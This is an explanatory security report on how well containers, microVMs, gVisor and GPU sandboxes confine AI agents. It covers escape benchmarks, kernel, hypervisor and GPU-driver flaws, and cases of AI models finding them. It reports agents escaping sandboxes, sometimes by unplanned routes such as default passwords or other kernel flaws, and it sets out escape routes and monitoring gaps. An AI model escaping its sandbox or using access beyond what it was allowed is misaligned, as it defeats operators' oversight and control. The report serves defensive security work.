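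### Ways out that nobody planned

While building the benchmark, the researchers found that models had escaped in four unintended ways. Two of these used login credentials rather than any weakness in the containers. The software that created the virtual machines had left in place a well-known default password and a login key that anyone can download. The container could reach the virtual machine over the network, so models logged in. One model located the key on the web using information from its training.

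In the other two cases, a model ignored the kernel flaw that the task was built around and exploited another one in the same old kernel. Opus 4.5 did this with Dirty COW, even though it never solved the task built around Dirty COW, so a zero on one task doesn't show that a model can't exploit that flaw. The full table lists two successes for Opus 4.5 on the level 5 task where it used this shortcut, but the main text reports none at that level.

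The researchers closed all four routes, then read the transcripts of successful runs to look for more. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* cites one of these episodes as a sign of how easily gaps appear in sandboxes "even when designed by security-conscious teams". I think that understates the problem, because these specialists were building a test of escape and had more reason than almost anyone to check every route, yet they missed the default password. The password was also outside the container, in the software that managed the virtual machine. OpenAI's o1 took a similar route in 2024, when it found an exposed Docker control interface during a hacking test. An operator who checks only the container's settings would miss this sort of gap.

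### How far the scores carry

SandboxEscapeBench measures how often a model escapes from containers that each have at least one planted flaw. A real container may have no flaw that the agent can reach, so the chance of a real escape is roughly the chance that a reachable flaw exists multiplied by the chance that the agent exploits it. The benchmark estimates only the second of these.

The test also favours the model in other respects. Nobody watches the run or shuts it down for suspicious behaviour, so the model doesn't need to avoid detection. It is told to escape, so the scores don't measure how often an agent would try on its own initiative. The flaws are also well known, and much of the public exploit code for them was probably in the models' training data.

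Other features make the scores too low. The agents had no web search, long-term memory or specialised tools, all of which a serious attacker would provide. The scores are also imprecise, because each model attempted each task only five times. When a model succeeds all five times, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 57% to 100%.

The evaluation did not cover hypervisors, hardware flaws or persuading a human to help. A model that read the flag had escaped the container but not the virtual machine around it, so its score is not evidence that models can escape virtual machines.

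### Does any of this apply to a patched container?

One could argue that the benchmark shows only that old software is unsafe, which was already known. None of the 18 planned routes would exist if the kernel were patched and the container properly configured, and AISI notes that every successful breakout in the first round used a flaw that was already public.

The objection is correct about the benchmark, and other tests suggest that ordinary kernel flaws are much harder for models to exploit than famous ones. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 193 real Linux kernel flaws taken from an exploit competition and automated bug reports. An agent started as a restricted process inside a virtual machine, with a description of one flaw and a program that triggered it, and had two hours to gain kernel privileges. GPT-5.5 succeeded with 22 flaws and Mythos Preview with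 12, while no other model succeeded with more than one.

The researchers then repeated the solved tasks with two standard defences switched on, one that loads the kernel at an unpredictable place in memory and one that restricts user namespaces. The number of tasks the two models solved fell to 8 and 3. Even when told about a flaw, the better model exploited only about 11% of the flaws without these defences and 4% with them. Some of the flaws may not be exploitable, so the success rates for those that are exploitable are probably higher.

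The agents didn't always use the flaw they were given, however. Across the whole benchmark, which also covers a browser component and ordinary programs, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them through a different flaw. Usually the agent had noticed a better one nearby. In a few runs it decided the given flaw was useless and began searching the source code for others.

Patching also takes time, and models have made the delay more dangerous. *Do containers still contain?* (June 2026), by the security blogger raesene, describes an experiment with CIFSwitch (CVE-2026-46243), a kernel flaw that developers had just fixed. A published exploit already let an ordinary user become root on an unpatched machine, but raesene didn't know whether it could be made to work from inside a container and lacked the skill to find out. Given the exploit and disposable virtual machines for testing, Claude Opus 4.6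 produced a working escape from container to host in two hours for $13.

### New flaws

Even a fully updated container is exposed to flaws that nobody has reported. The kernel flaw Copy Fail went unreported until April 2026. Xint Code's *Copy Fail* reports that the company's AI tool found it after about an hour of scanning the kernel's cryptographic code. Xint Code sells such scans, so it has an interest in making the discovery sound easy. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) credits the discovery to a human researcher, Taeyang Lee, assisted by AI analysis. Im's follow-up, *Copy Fail* (2026), showed that an attacker could use the flaw to get from a Kubernetes container to root on the host.

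RefluXFS (CVE-2026-64600) had a similar origin. Qualys' *RefluXFS* (2026) describes how the security firm asked Mythos Preview to find a flaw like Dirty COW in the Linux kernel. The first attempts failed, but after the researchers refined their prompts, they and the model found a timing error in XFS, a Linux file system. The error lets an ordinary user overwrite protected files and become root, even with SELinux enforcing its rules. Qualys presents it as an attack by a local user, which doesn't necessarily allow escape from a container.

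Models have also found flaws in container software. An unreleased Anthropic model discovered CVE-2026-41579, the runc flaw of 2026. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-N6TD9MF6 · opencontainers/runc*, the company logged it on 9 April 2026 and runc's developers released a fix on 13 June. Claude rated the flaw's severity as high, while the developers rated it as medium. The developers' rating seems more accurate for an agent that is already inside a container, since the attack needs a malicious image and doesn't work under Docker.

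In each of these cases people chose the code to search, and in the Qualys case they had to steer the model before it found anything. Newer models need less help. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had by itself built exploits that gave an ordinary Linux user root access. OpenAI reports that in expert-led tests GPT-6 Astra, released in September, found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to get from an ordinary account to root. The company concluded that it had reached the "Critical" level on OpenAI's scale of hacking ability, meaning that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

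Some headline results were easier to achieve than they sound. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a browser exploit that worked with the browser's content sandbox switched off. The benchmark scores still point in the same direction as OpenAI's tests. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives ExploitGym scores of 42% for Astra, 30% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, and 22% for Claude Opus 5. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks, or 17%. The settings may differ, and the scores aren't rates of container escape because they cover browser and ordinary programs as well as the kernel.

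Companies measured many of these abilities with their safety filters off. With the filters on, OpenAI's service blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts at ExploitGym, usually before the agent ran a command. An agent using a filtered service is therefore less dangerous than its benchmark score suggests, as long as the filter detects its attacks.

Nobody seems to have published SandboxEscapeBench scores for models newer than GPT-5.5. The public tasks would be a weak test of those models, since the hardest take a professional about two hours and Mythos Preview has solved them all. A more useful test would be to give a model weeks to find its own way out of a fully patched, hardened container. AISI has kept back a private set of tasks, but results on those tasks aren't public. An operator who relies on patching depends on someone else reporting each unknown flaw before the agent finds it, and models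 are now good enough at finding such flaws that this is too risky when anything valuable is at stake.

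## Do microVMs and user-space kernels hold better?

MicroVMs and user-space kernels both keep an agent's code from calling the host's kernel directly. A microVM is a fast-starting virtual machine with very few simulated devices and its own complete Linux kernel. A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that answers most of a sandbox's system calls itself, so that few reach the host's kernel. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) wrote to run its customers' code, is the best-known microVM system, and Google's gVisor is the main user-space kernel. Kata Containers wraps a virtual machine so that Kubernetes can manage it like a container.

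### One file, three routes

When an agent's code opens a file in an ordinary container, the request goes straight to the host's kernel, which looks up the path, checks permissions and reads the file. The agent chooses the path, the options and the timing, and one exploitable flaw in the kernel code that handles them is enough to let it escape to the host.

In gVisor the request stops at a process called the Sentry. According to gVisor's documentation, each sandbox has its own Sentry, which intercepts and handles the application's system calls, and each container has a helper called the Gofer, which provides access to files. Google wrote the Sentry in Go, a language that prevents most of the memory errors behind kernel exploits. In the original design, the Sentry went through the Gofer for every file it needed from the host. Since 2023 it has opened most files itself by default, under tight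 restrictions, because going through the Gofer each time was slow.

An agent that finds a flaw in the Sentry gains control of a process with few privileges and a strict system-call filter. It then needs a second flaw, in the part of the host's kernel that the filter leaves open. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reported that the Sentry handled over 200 of Linux's roughly 300 system calls while using only about 55 itself.

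In a Firecracker microVM, the request goes to the guest kernel, which runs inside the virtual machine. The guest kernel looks up the file in its own file system. If the contents are already in the guest's memory, the host is not involved. Otherwise, the guest kernel requests the missing blocks from a simulated disk. The processor then transfers control to KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, and KVM notifies Firecracker, an ordinary process on the host. Firecracker checks the request and reads the blocks from the file that stores the simulated disk's contents.

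An agent with root inside the guest can put anything into that request. A flaw in Firecracker's device code could give the agent control of the Firecracker process, but that process runs in a jail, so the agent would need another flaw to get further. A flaw in KVM is worse because KVM is part of the host's kernel, outside the jail.

Kata works in much the same way, but many installations share a host folder with the guest instead of simulating a disk. The guest then forwards file requests to a helper process on the host, which opens the files there, so host software receives the file path the agent chose. Kata also lets the operator choose the program that simulates the devices, and some options are far larger than Firecracker.

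### How much code is left to attack

AWS engineers built Firecracker to replace QEMU, the program that simulates devices for most Linux virtual machines (Agache et al., NSDI 2020). QEMU has more than 1.4 million lines of code and can simulate over 40 devices, including sound cards and USB ports. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines, written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors. It simulates little more than a disk, a network card, a serial console and part of a keyboard controller, and at its release it could not attach a GPU. Both programs also depend on KVM, which adds 120,000 lines.

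The jail around Firecracker resembles a container. *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (2026), by the security researcher antiTree, explains that a program called the jailer starts as root and sets up a separate file tree, namespaces, control groups and resource limits. It then drops its privileges and replaces itself with Firecracker. In the 2020 design, the filter on the Firecracker process allowed only 24 system calls, far fewer than Docker's default filter allows.

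The jailer itself had a flaw on ARM processors. It wrote to a file and changed the file's owner without checking that it was the right file, so someone able to tamper with the jail's files during setup might have redirected the jailer to a file on the host. AWS fixed this in 2026.

A system can reduce the attack surface of the host's kernel and still run a lot of its code. In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift recorded which kernel code ran on the host under Linux containers, gVisor and Firecracker. Both gVisor and Firecracker ran substantially more of it than ordinary Linux programs did, and gVisor ran largely the same code as containers, though with different frequency. This is evidence against the claim that these systems barely use the host's kernel. But an attacker can't necessarily control all the code that runs. An agent in a container makes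 system calls directly to the host's kernel, with arguments it chooses. In gVisor, the Sentry makes those calls, so an agent usually has to take over the Sentry before it can send the host's kernel the unusual request that an exploit needs.

### What the extra isolation costs

A microVM takes about 125 milliseconds to start and adds about 3 MB of memory, according to Lin's (2026) summary of the Firecracker paper in *Paper Notes*. The guest's kernel and files take up additional memory. Disk access was the weak point in 2020. Agache and colleagues measured about 13,000 small reads per second through Firecracker on hardware capable of 340,000.

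How much gVisor slows a program depends on what the program does. Young and colleagues found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, large downloads took 2.8 times as long, and opening a file through the Gofer took up to 216 times as long. The 2023 change was meant to speed up file opening. A more recent personal blog, *A tour of the gVisor front*, reports slowdowns of 1.41 times for computing file checksums, 5.79 times for the web server Nginx, and 10 to 12 times for a database exchanging tiny messages.

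gVisor's *Performance Guide* separates overhead that is built into the design, such as the extra layer that every system call passes through, from overhead that comes from the implementation, such as network code that is less efficient than Linux's and may improve. Both are small for programs that make few system calls. According to gVisor (2021), Ant, a Chinese payments company, ran gVisor in production and found an overhead below 1% for 70% of its applications and below 3% for another 25%.

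Coding agents are closer to the high end of the overhead range, because installing packages and compiling programs means opening thousands of small files. But an agent often waits several seconds for the model's next reply, so nobody will notice an extra eighth of a second at startup. For most agents, a microVM adds little overhead compared with running the model.

### Flaws in simulated devices

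VENOM (CVE-2015-3456) was a flaw in QEMU's simulated floppy-disk controller, which the security firm CrowdStrike disclosed in May 2015. It let code with root privileges in a virtual machine corrupt the memory of the QEMU process on the host and possibly take over that process. The flaw was eleven years old, and it affected even virtual machines with no floppy drive configured, because QEMU included the controller by default. Developers released fixes the same month. The basic argument for microVMs such as Firecracker, which has no floppy controller, is that simulating fewer devices leaves less code to attack.

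Attackers were already exploiting three flaws in VMware's ESXi hypervisor when Broadcom, VMware's owner, fixed them in March 2025. The most serious, CVE-2025-22224, let an administrator inside a virtual machine run code in the host process that serves that machine. ESXi sandboxes this process, much as Firecracker sandboxes its own, but CVE-2025-22225 let an attacker who controlled the process escape the sandbox by writing to the host's kernel. CVE-2025-22226 leaked the process's memory.

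Firecracker's device code has had flaws too. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes one in an off-by-default feature for connecting devices to the guest. An attacker with root in the guest could crash the Firecracker process or possibly run code on the host, though running code also required a custom guest kernel or particular snapshot settings. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fixed the flaw, and AWS says none of its own services were affected.

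The software that manages a virtual machine can fail even if the devices don't. In 2020, the security researcher Yuval Avrahami reported that an attacker who controlled a guest could make Kata's runtime mount a container's files over a folder on the host, and possibly run code there (CVE-2020-2026). Kata 1.10.5 and 1.11.1 fixed the flaw. In early versions of gVisor, the filter around the Sentry allowed a system call for renaming files, so an attacker who had already taken over the Sentry could rename files on the host (CVE-2018-16359). Google fixed this in August 2018.

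### Flaws in the hypervisor core and the host's kernel

Two flaws of 2026 were in the KVM code that tracks how a guest's memory maps onto the host's. The first, Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), affects both Intel and AMD processors, as Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports. An attacker needs root in the guest, which anyone who rents a cloud server normally has. OODAloop's *New Januscape Linux flaw allows VM escape on Intel AMD devices* adds that the attacker could then run code as root on the host and take over every other guest, or crash the machine. The flaw had been in Linux for about 16 years before developers patched it in June 2026. When it became public in July, UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* said that no attacks using it were known, and advised administrators to check with their Linux vendor for a patch.

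Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) is harder to reach. According to GajShield's *New Zapscape KVM flaw could let privileged L1 guest code escape*, it matters only where the operator lets untrusted guests run their own virtual machines, which is called nested virtualization. A public demonstration created a root-owned file on the host. Few agents need nested virtualization, and turning it off for untrusted guests blocks this route.

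PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) is the most awkward case for Firecracker, although the flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, not in Firecracker or KVM. Guests can reach that code because a microVM's simulated network card passes packets to the host's kernel. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes how Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found the flaw during a public challenge set by Vercel, a web-hosting company that runs customers' code in Firecracker. Each specially made packet sent from inside a microVM on Vercel's live service returned about 32 bytes of the host's memory. On his own machines, set up to match Vercel's, Yibelo also crashed the host and gained root on it.

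Vercel said nobody had demonstrated access to a customer's files or secrets. The fix adds a missing check in five places in the kernel, and its developer calls it a defence-in-depth measure rather than a complete solution. In early November, OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026) reported that someone had demonstrated a way to use the flaw to escape Firecracker and run code as root on the host, which makes patching more urgent. The jail offered little protection against PwnEscape because Firecracker has to pass the guest's packets to the host.

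### Flaws in the processor

Even if their software is perfect, virtual machines on one host still share its processor. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will run next, based on what programs did earlier. VMScape (CVE-2025-40300), an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, uses a guest virtual machine to influence the predictions the processor makes for the host. According to the researchers' summary, which Openwall (2025) reproduces, every AMD Zen processor up to Zen 5 fails to isolate the host's predictions from the guest's influence. Some older Intel processors have the same weakness.

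The attack reads the memory of the host process, such as QEMU, that simulates the guest's devices. It leaked 32 bytes per second and recovered disk encryption keys in about 18 minutes, according to OODAloop's *VMScape*. That rate is far too slow to copy a host's whole memory, but a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes and would leak in one second, so most of the 18 minutes must have gone into preparing the attack and finding the key.

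Linux now clears the processor's record of past behaviour before returning from a guest to that process. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40300* notes that this most slows programs that switch between the two often, such as those that use simulated devices heavily. Giving each tenant a separate machine is a more thorough remedy that also covers flaws nobody has found yet. It passes the neighbour test because tenants no longer share hardware, but it costs more and does not protect the host's own secrets.

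### What a hypervisor escape is worth

Bounties give a rough idea of how hard these flaws are to find. Google's kvmCTF programme, which invites researchers to attack a virtual machine running on KVM, offers $250,000 for a full escape, $100,000 for writing to any chosen part of the host's memory, $50,000 for reading any part, and $20,000 for a crash (Google, 2024). The flaw must be previously unknown and in KVM itself, so a bug in QEMU doesn't qualify. Januscape earned the full $250,000.

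Attacks on other targets earn much less. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that competitors earned $908,750 for 39 previously unknown flaws in a range of products during the first two days of the hacking contest in May 2026. The average was about $23,300 per flaw, less than a tenth of what Google pays for a KVM escape. At the previous year's contest, a competitor won $150,000 for the contest's first successful attack on ESXi.

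Prices depend on how rare a flaw is and how much the buyer wants it. They are also based on a human specialist doing the work, so they are a poor guide to how hard that work would be for an agent.

### AI models against virtual machines

In the clearest public test of such an agent, a researcher at the security firm Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to break out of a QEMU virtual machine on a Linux computer and read a file on the host (*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, 2026). The researcher counts three escapes, although the first attempt, which used Januscape, only froze the host. After an update, the agent got out through flaws in a networking library. The library's developers had already fixed them, but the computer's Linux distribution, Debian 12, had not yet passed on the fixes. The researcher then installed the newest version of QEMU with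 only the features he needed. The agent found several previously unknown flaws in QEMU, KVM and the networking library, and escaped again.

The set-up helped the agent, which started on the host and had a login to the virtual machine. It could therefore probably inspect the host's software more easily than an agent confined from the start. The host also ran with protections against processor flaws switched off, and the researcher restarted the host whenever it froze. Even so, the agent worked for hours with little guidance, and the last escape relied on more than neglected updates.

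The same agent failed to escape from Firecracker, but it froze the host using kernel flaws that developers had already fixed in the newest Linux version. Trail of Bits calls Firecracker "a substantially harder target" but thinks the agent might have succeeded with more time.

Models have contributed to other discoveries. Yibelo told The Hacker News that GPT-5.6 Sol was the "primary reasoning engine" in the research behind PwnEscape, while people directed the work and checked its results. AWS credits Anthropic with reporting CVE-2026-5747, but doesn't say whether a model found it.

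### Fewer flaws, or fewer people looking?

The main argument for microVMs is that they turn serious kernel flaws into minor problems. In a microVM, an exploit for Copy Fail, GhostLock or SCTPhantom would at most give the agent control of the guest kernel, which an operator should assume the agent already has. E2B, which sells microVM sandboxes, says in *Not affected by Copy Fail* that it had built its guest kernels without the vulnerable feature. E2B has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound. An operator who moved from containers to Firecracker at the start of 2026 would have avoided most of the year's known escapes but would still have been exposed to PwnEscape.

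A short list of known flaws might only mean that few people have searched. Januscape supports this suspicion, since it survived for 16 years in code that much of the cloud industry depends on, and Zapscape was found in the same part of KVM within months. ESXi and KVM have attracted skilled attackers and large prizes for years, but Firecracker and gVisor are younger and have fewer users than the Linux kernel. Vercel's challenge is some evidence against the suspicion. Vercel offered up to a million dollars in total and paid only for demonstrations that broke the boundary. The most serious flaw the challenge uncovered was in the host's kernel rather than in Firecracker.

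The number of layers can also overstate how well an agent is confined. Suppose there is a 10% chance in some period that Firecracker's device code has a flaw the agent can use, and a 10% chance that the jail has one. If the two are independent, there is only a 1% chance that the agent can get through both. But a flaw in KVM or in the host's networking code bypasses both layers. If the chance of such a flaw is 5%, the chance of escape is about 6%, and hardening the jail further will barely change it. At that point, updating the host's kernel promptly and building it without features the host doesn't need help more than adding another layer above it.

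A patched microVM is still clearly better than a patched container for an agent that may try to escape, and gVisor is a reasonable choice where an operator can't run virtual machines. Neither makes it safe to keep valuable secrets on the same host or to let a capable agent spend weeks trying to escape unobserved. Trail of Bits recommends limiting how long an agent can run, starting each job in a fresh environment, and monitoring the agent.

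The findings above concern only the host and neighbour tests. On the outward test, a virtual machine is no better than a container, because its network card delivers whatever packets the guest sends unless separate software stops them. That software can fail even when the virtual machine works as intended, as happened in Claude Cowork. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the security startup AIR found a way past the network filter in Vercel's sandbox that an agent could have used to send data to destinations its operator had not approved.

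## What changes when the sandbox is given a GPU?

Most agents' sandboxes have no GPU. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once, and language models run on large numbers of them. But those GPUs are usually in the model provider's data centre, while the agent's commands run on an ordinary processor somewhere else. Code in the sandbox has no more access to the provider's GPUs than someone typing into a chat window. According to Northflank, a cloud company that sells sandboxes with GPUs, most sandbox platforms couldn't supply a GPU anyway, because they use Firecracker, which can't give a virtual machine access to one.

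The risks in this section arise when the agent's own code can use a GPU. An agent doing machine-learning research may need to train a small model or speed up a GPU program. A company may also run a model on its own server alongside untrusted code. NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs used for AI, offers an agent sandbox that can give the container access to the GPU for either purpose.

An agent that only needs a model's answers can send its questions over the network to a server program that controls the GPU, so it doesn't need access to the GPU itself. The agent might still attack that program, and OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), a warning to research-computing centres, mentions flaws in two such programs made by NVIDIA. But operators can restrict a server to a few kinds of request much more easily than they can restrict a GPU.

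### The path from a program to the GPU

Suppose an agent writes a Python program that trains a model using CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general computation on GPUs. The CUDA library runs inside the container with the agent's privileges. The agent can therefore alter or replace the library, so checks inside it provide no protection against the agent.

To operate the GPU, the library needs NVIDIA's kernel driver, which runs in the host's kernel. The library reaches the driver through a few special files in the container that represent the GPU, using a general-purpose system call that carries whatever commands a device needs. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), a design document, lists 14 types of request that a minimal CUDA program made to the main part of the driver. One of these is a wrapper for a second layer of commands.

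The driver passes instructions to the GPU, where firmware (software that runs on small processors inside the device) helps manage the work. Most of the data travels separately from these instructions. The driver sets up memory that the program and the GPU can both use, and the program reads and writes it without further system calls. The GPU can also fetch data from the machine's main memory by itself (direct memory access), after the driver has asked Linux to pin that memory, which keeps it in the same physical place until the GPU has finished. Software that inspects system calls can therefore detect a program arranging a transfer, but can't read the data that moves.

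Direct memory access would be dangerous without limits. A recent data-centre GPU can copy roughly 55 gigabytes per second from main memory, so with unrestricted access it could read all 500 gigabytes of a server's memory in about nine seconds.

The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach. The host's kernel gives it a table of permitted addresses for each device, and the IOMMU blocks requests for any other address. If a malicious program makes the GPU try to access a page of memory that the kernel never assigned to it, the request fails.

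However, the IOMMU normally distinguishes between devices, not between the programs that use them. When two containers share one GPU, their transfers come from the same device, and only the driver and the GPU's own memory tables keep the containers' memory separate. The IOMMU enforces whatever table it has, so it can't correct a driver that assigns the wrong memory. Some operators let devices bypass it because it can slow transfers between GPUs. It also has no effect on requests that programs send to the driver.

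### Escapes through the set-up code

An ordinary container doesn't include the GPU's special files, so other software has to add them. Most systems use the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs on the host each time a GPU container starts and adds these files along with the NVIDIA libraries that match the driver. Like runc, the toolkit has root privileges on the host and handles files from the container's image before the container's restrictions are fully in force, and it has failed in similar ways.

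Wiz, a cloud-security company, found CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit that NVIDIA disclosed in September 2024. The toolkit checked where certain library files in the image were, then made them available in the container without checking again. A malicious image could change the files in between, so that the toolkit exposed the host's entire file system instead. At first the container could only read the host's files, but Wiz used that access to take full control of the host. At some cloud providers, the flaw gave access to an entire Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers, so the container failed the neighbour test as well as the host test.

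To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to control the container image, and someone had to run it. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024), the flaw affected versions up to 1.16.1 in their default configuration. NVIDIA's first fix, released in September 2024, was incomplete, as Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reported. An attacker who controlled the image could still bypass the new check and reach the host's files. This second flaw became CVE-2025-23359, and version 1.17.4 fixed both in February 2025. Operators who installed the September update immediately therefore remained exposed to an escape from container to host for about four more months.

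gVisor offered less protection than usual, because the toolkit does its work on the host, outside the Sentry. Wiz confirmed that a malicious image could bring the host's files into a gVisor sandbox. Its method of then taking over the host didn't work unchanged on some Linux distributions.

The third flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was simpler. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that a privileged set-up program on the host accepted settings from the container image, including some that affect which code a program loads, so an image could make the host run an attacker's code as root. The attacker again had to supply the image, but Wiz needed only a three-line file to define its malicious one. Wiz reported the flaw at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in May 2025, and NVIDIA disclosed it in July with a severity of 9.0 out of 10. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixed it, and operators who couldn't update could turn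 off the set-up program. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) includes a CISA assessment that found no known exploitation, but CISA made it the day after the flaw's entry appeared, so it is weak evidence about later exploitation.

The Container Device Interface, a newer standard for describing devices to containers, avoids the code behind CVE-2024-0132, but using it could have exposed an operator to CVE-2025-23266. In toolkit versions before 1.17.5, that flaw affected only the mode that uses this interface.

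An agent inside a running container usually can't exploit any of these flaws, because the toolkit finishes its work before the agent's first command runs and the operator normally chose the image. The agent could exploit them if it can build images and start GPU containers from them, or submit jobs to a cluster with an image of its choice. Research agents may well need to do this, because machine-learning projects often depend on particular versions of many libraries. It is safer for the operator to build and approve the images and let the agent install what it needs after the container has started. If the operator saves an agent's container for reuse, the saved copy should also count as an untrusted image.

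### Flaws in the driver

An agent with a GPU can send requests to the driver from its first command, regardless of who supplied the container image. The driver runs with kernel privileges, so a flaw in it can be as serious as one in Linux itself. Giving the agent a GPU therefore exposes a large body of extra kernel code, even if the operator has reduced the number of system calls the agent can make.

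A system-call filter does little to limit which GPU driver commands an agent can use, because the details that matter are in memory the filter can't inspect. NVIDIA says that adding a GPU to its agent sandbox leaves every other restriction in place, including the system-call filter and the limits on files and network traffic, but none of them controls which commands the driver accepts. The sandbox software has also had flaws. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that in August NVIDIA fixed 18 vulnerabilities in two of its agent products, including a sandbox escape with a severity score of 9.9.

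NVIDIA discloses driver flaws in batches, and the batch of 30 September 2026 was far larger than earlier ones. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for October 2025 listed at least six flaws, and its *Security Bulletin* (2026) for January 2026 listed five. For May 2026, TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counts 14, while Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) counts 15. The September bulletin listed 114, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). Of these, 98 were in the driver, with 63 rated high severity and 35 medium. The other 16 were in software that divides a GPU among virtual machines. The worst of those 16, CVE-2026-47574, has a severity score of 9.9, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026).

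The September total may have grown for the same reason as the Linux kernel's CVE count, and it isn't a count of escapes either. It covers Windows as well as Linux, and some of the flaws can only crash a machine, as was true of three of the six listed in October 2025. NVIDIA usually describes each flaw in a sentence or two. In 2023, gVisor's developers said this was too little detail to work out how many of the flaws their filtering would block.

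Severity ratings can also mislead an operator who runs agents. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187* describes the worst flaw in the May bulletin, in which the Linux driver uses memory it has already released, which might let an attacker gain higher privileges or run code. TechRadar reports a severity of 8.8 for this flaw, but Cybersecurity Help rates everything in the bulletin as low, probably because an attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine. An agent with a GPU meets that condition from the start. OSG sensibly told research centres to first update shared GPU machines and those running untrusted programs.

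A flaw from December 2026 matches an agent's position even more closely. Schock (2026), in *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber*, reports that the driver checked permissions incorrectly, so an unprivileged user with access to the GPU could change memory that was supposed to be read-only and that the host also used (CVE-2026-65152). The flaw had a severity score of 8.8, and driver versions 580.196.11, 595.112.13 and 620.73.04 fixed it for most cards. Schock found no information on whether anyone had exploited it and mentions no demonstrated escape from a container, but considers machines that run GPU containers more exposed than a personal computer. NVIDIA credits the discovery to Eric Daniels of Modal, a company that rents out GPU computing. A month earlier, researchers had published two other flaws, NvRoot and ForgePtr, in NVIDIA's open-source kernel code.

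An attacker can reach the host through the GPU's memory as well as through the driver's code. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes an attack that gained root on a host by flipping bits in a workstation GPU's memory.

### Giving a virtual machine the whole GPU

With GPU passthrough, the host assigns an entire GPU to one virtual machine. NVIDIA's driver then runs in the guest's kernel instead of the host's. The hypervisor sets up the IOMMU so that the GPU can reach only that virtual machine's memory. If the agent exploits a driver flaw, it gains control only of the guest kernel. An attacker exploiting the three toolkit flaws would also have been confined to the virtual machine, provided the toolkit ran inside it.

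The agent can now send the GPU commands that the driver would normally refuse to pass on, so confinement depends on the IOMMU, the GPU's firmware and the host code that manages the device. The operator must also configure the hardware properly, because devices on the same switch on a server's circuit board can sometimes exchange data without going through the IOMMU. KVM flaws such as Januscape remain a danger.

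Passthrough also rules out Firecracker and some other microVMs. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* notes that the microVMs in Google's Kubernetes service don't support GPUs. The operator has to use a program that simulates or manages more devices, such as QEMU, and so loses some of the benefit of a microVM's smaller codebase. Northflank uses Kata for its GPU sandboxes where it can, and gVisor where it can't run virtual machines. Each virtual machine also occupies a whole GPU, which is expensive if the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model's next reply.

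Some of the GPU's state may outlast the tenant who used it. Data in its memory stays until something clears it, and the chip that stores its start-up code keeps its contents even without power. A provider can reset the GPU between tenants, but that doesn't prove that nobody has altered the stored firmware. NVIDIA's GPUs are designed to reject important firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed. This makes tampering much harder, but an attacker might still exploit a mistake in the signed firmware, and some of the flaws disclosed in September 2026 were in firmware.

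Nobody seems to have shown publicly that one cloud tenant can leave altered GPU firmware for the next. In 2019, however, the security firm Eclypsium changed the firmware of a management chip in a server rented from IBM, returned the server, and found the change still there when it rented the same machine again. An operator who expects serious escape attempts could reserve some GPUs for untrusted agents and never use them for more sensitive work.

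### Filtering access to the driver

gVisor leaves the driver in the host's kernel but puts the Sentry in front of it. When a program makes a request to the GPU, the Sentry copies the details into its own memory, passes the request to the real driver if gVisor supports it, and copies the result back. The driver never receives a type of request that gVisor's developers haven't implemented. Because gVisor supports computation but not graphics, it can leave out many of them. The Sentry also continues to handle ordinary system calls, so it still protects against flaws such as Copy Fail.

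The agent can still reach flaws in how the driver handles the requests CUDA needs, and exploiting one could give the agent control of the host's kernel without a separate flaw in the Sentry. Google Cloud warns that gVisor doesn't mitigate all NVIDIA driver vulnerabilities. The Sentry doesn't inspect the data that programs and the GPU exchange through shared memory, and the 2023 design did not aim to separate GPU workloads any better than the driver and hardware already do. If an agent took over the Sentry, the system-call filter around the Sentry could limit the types of request the agent sent to the driver, but not the contents of those requests.

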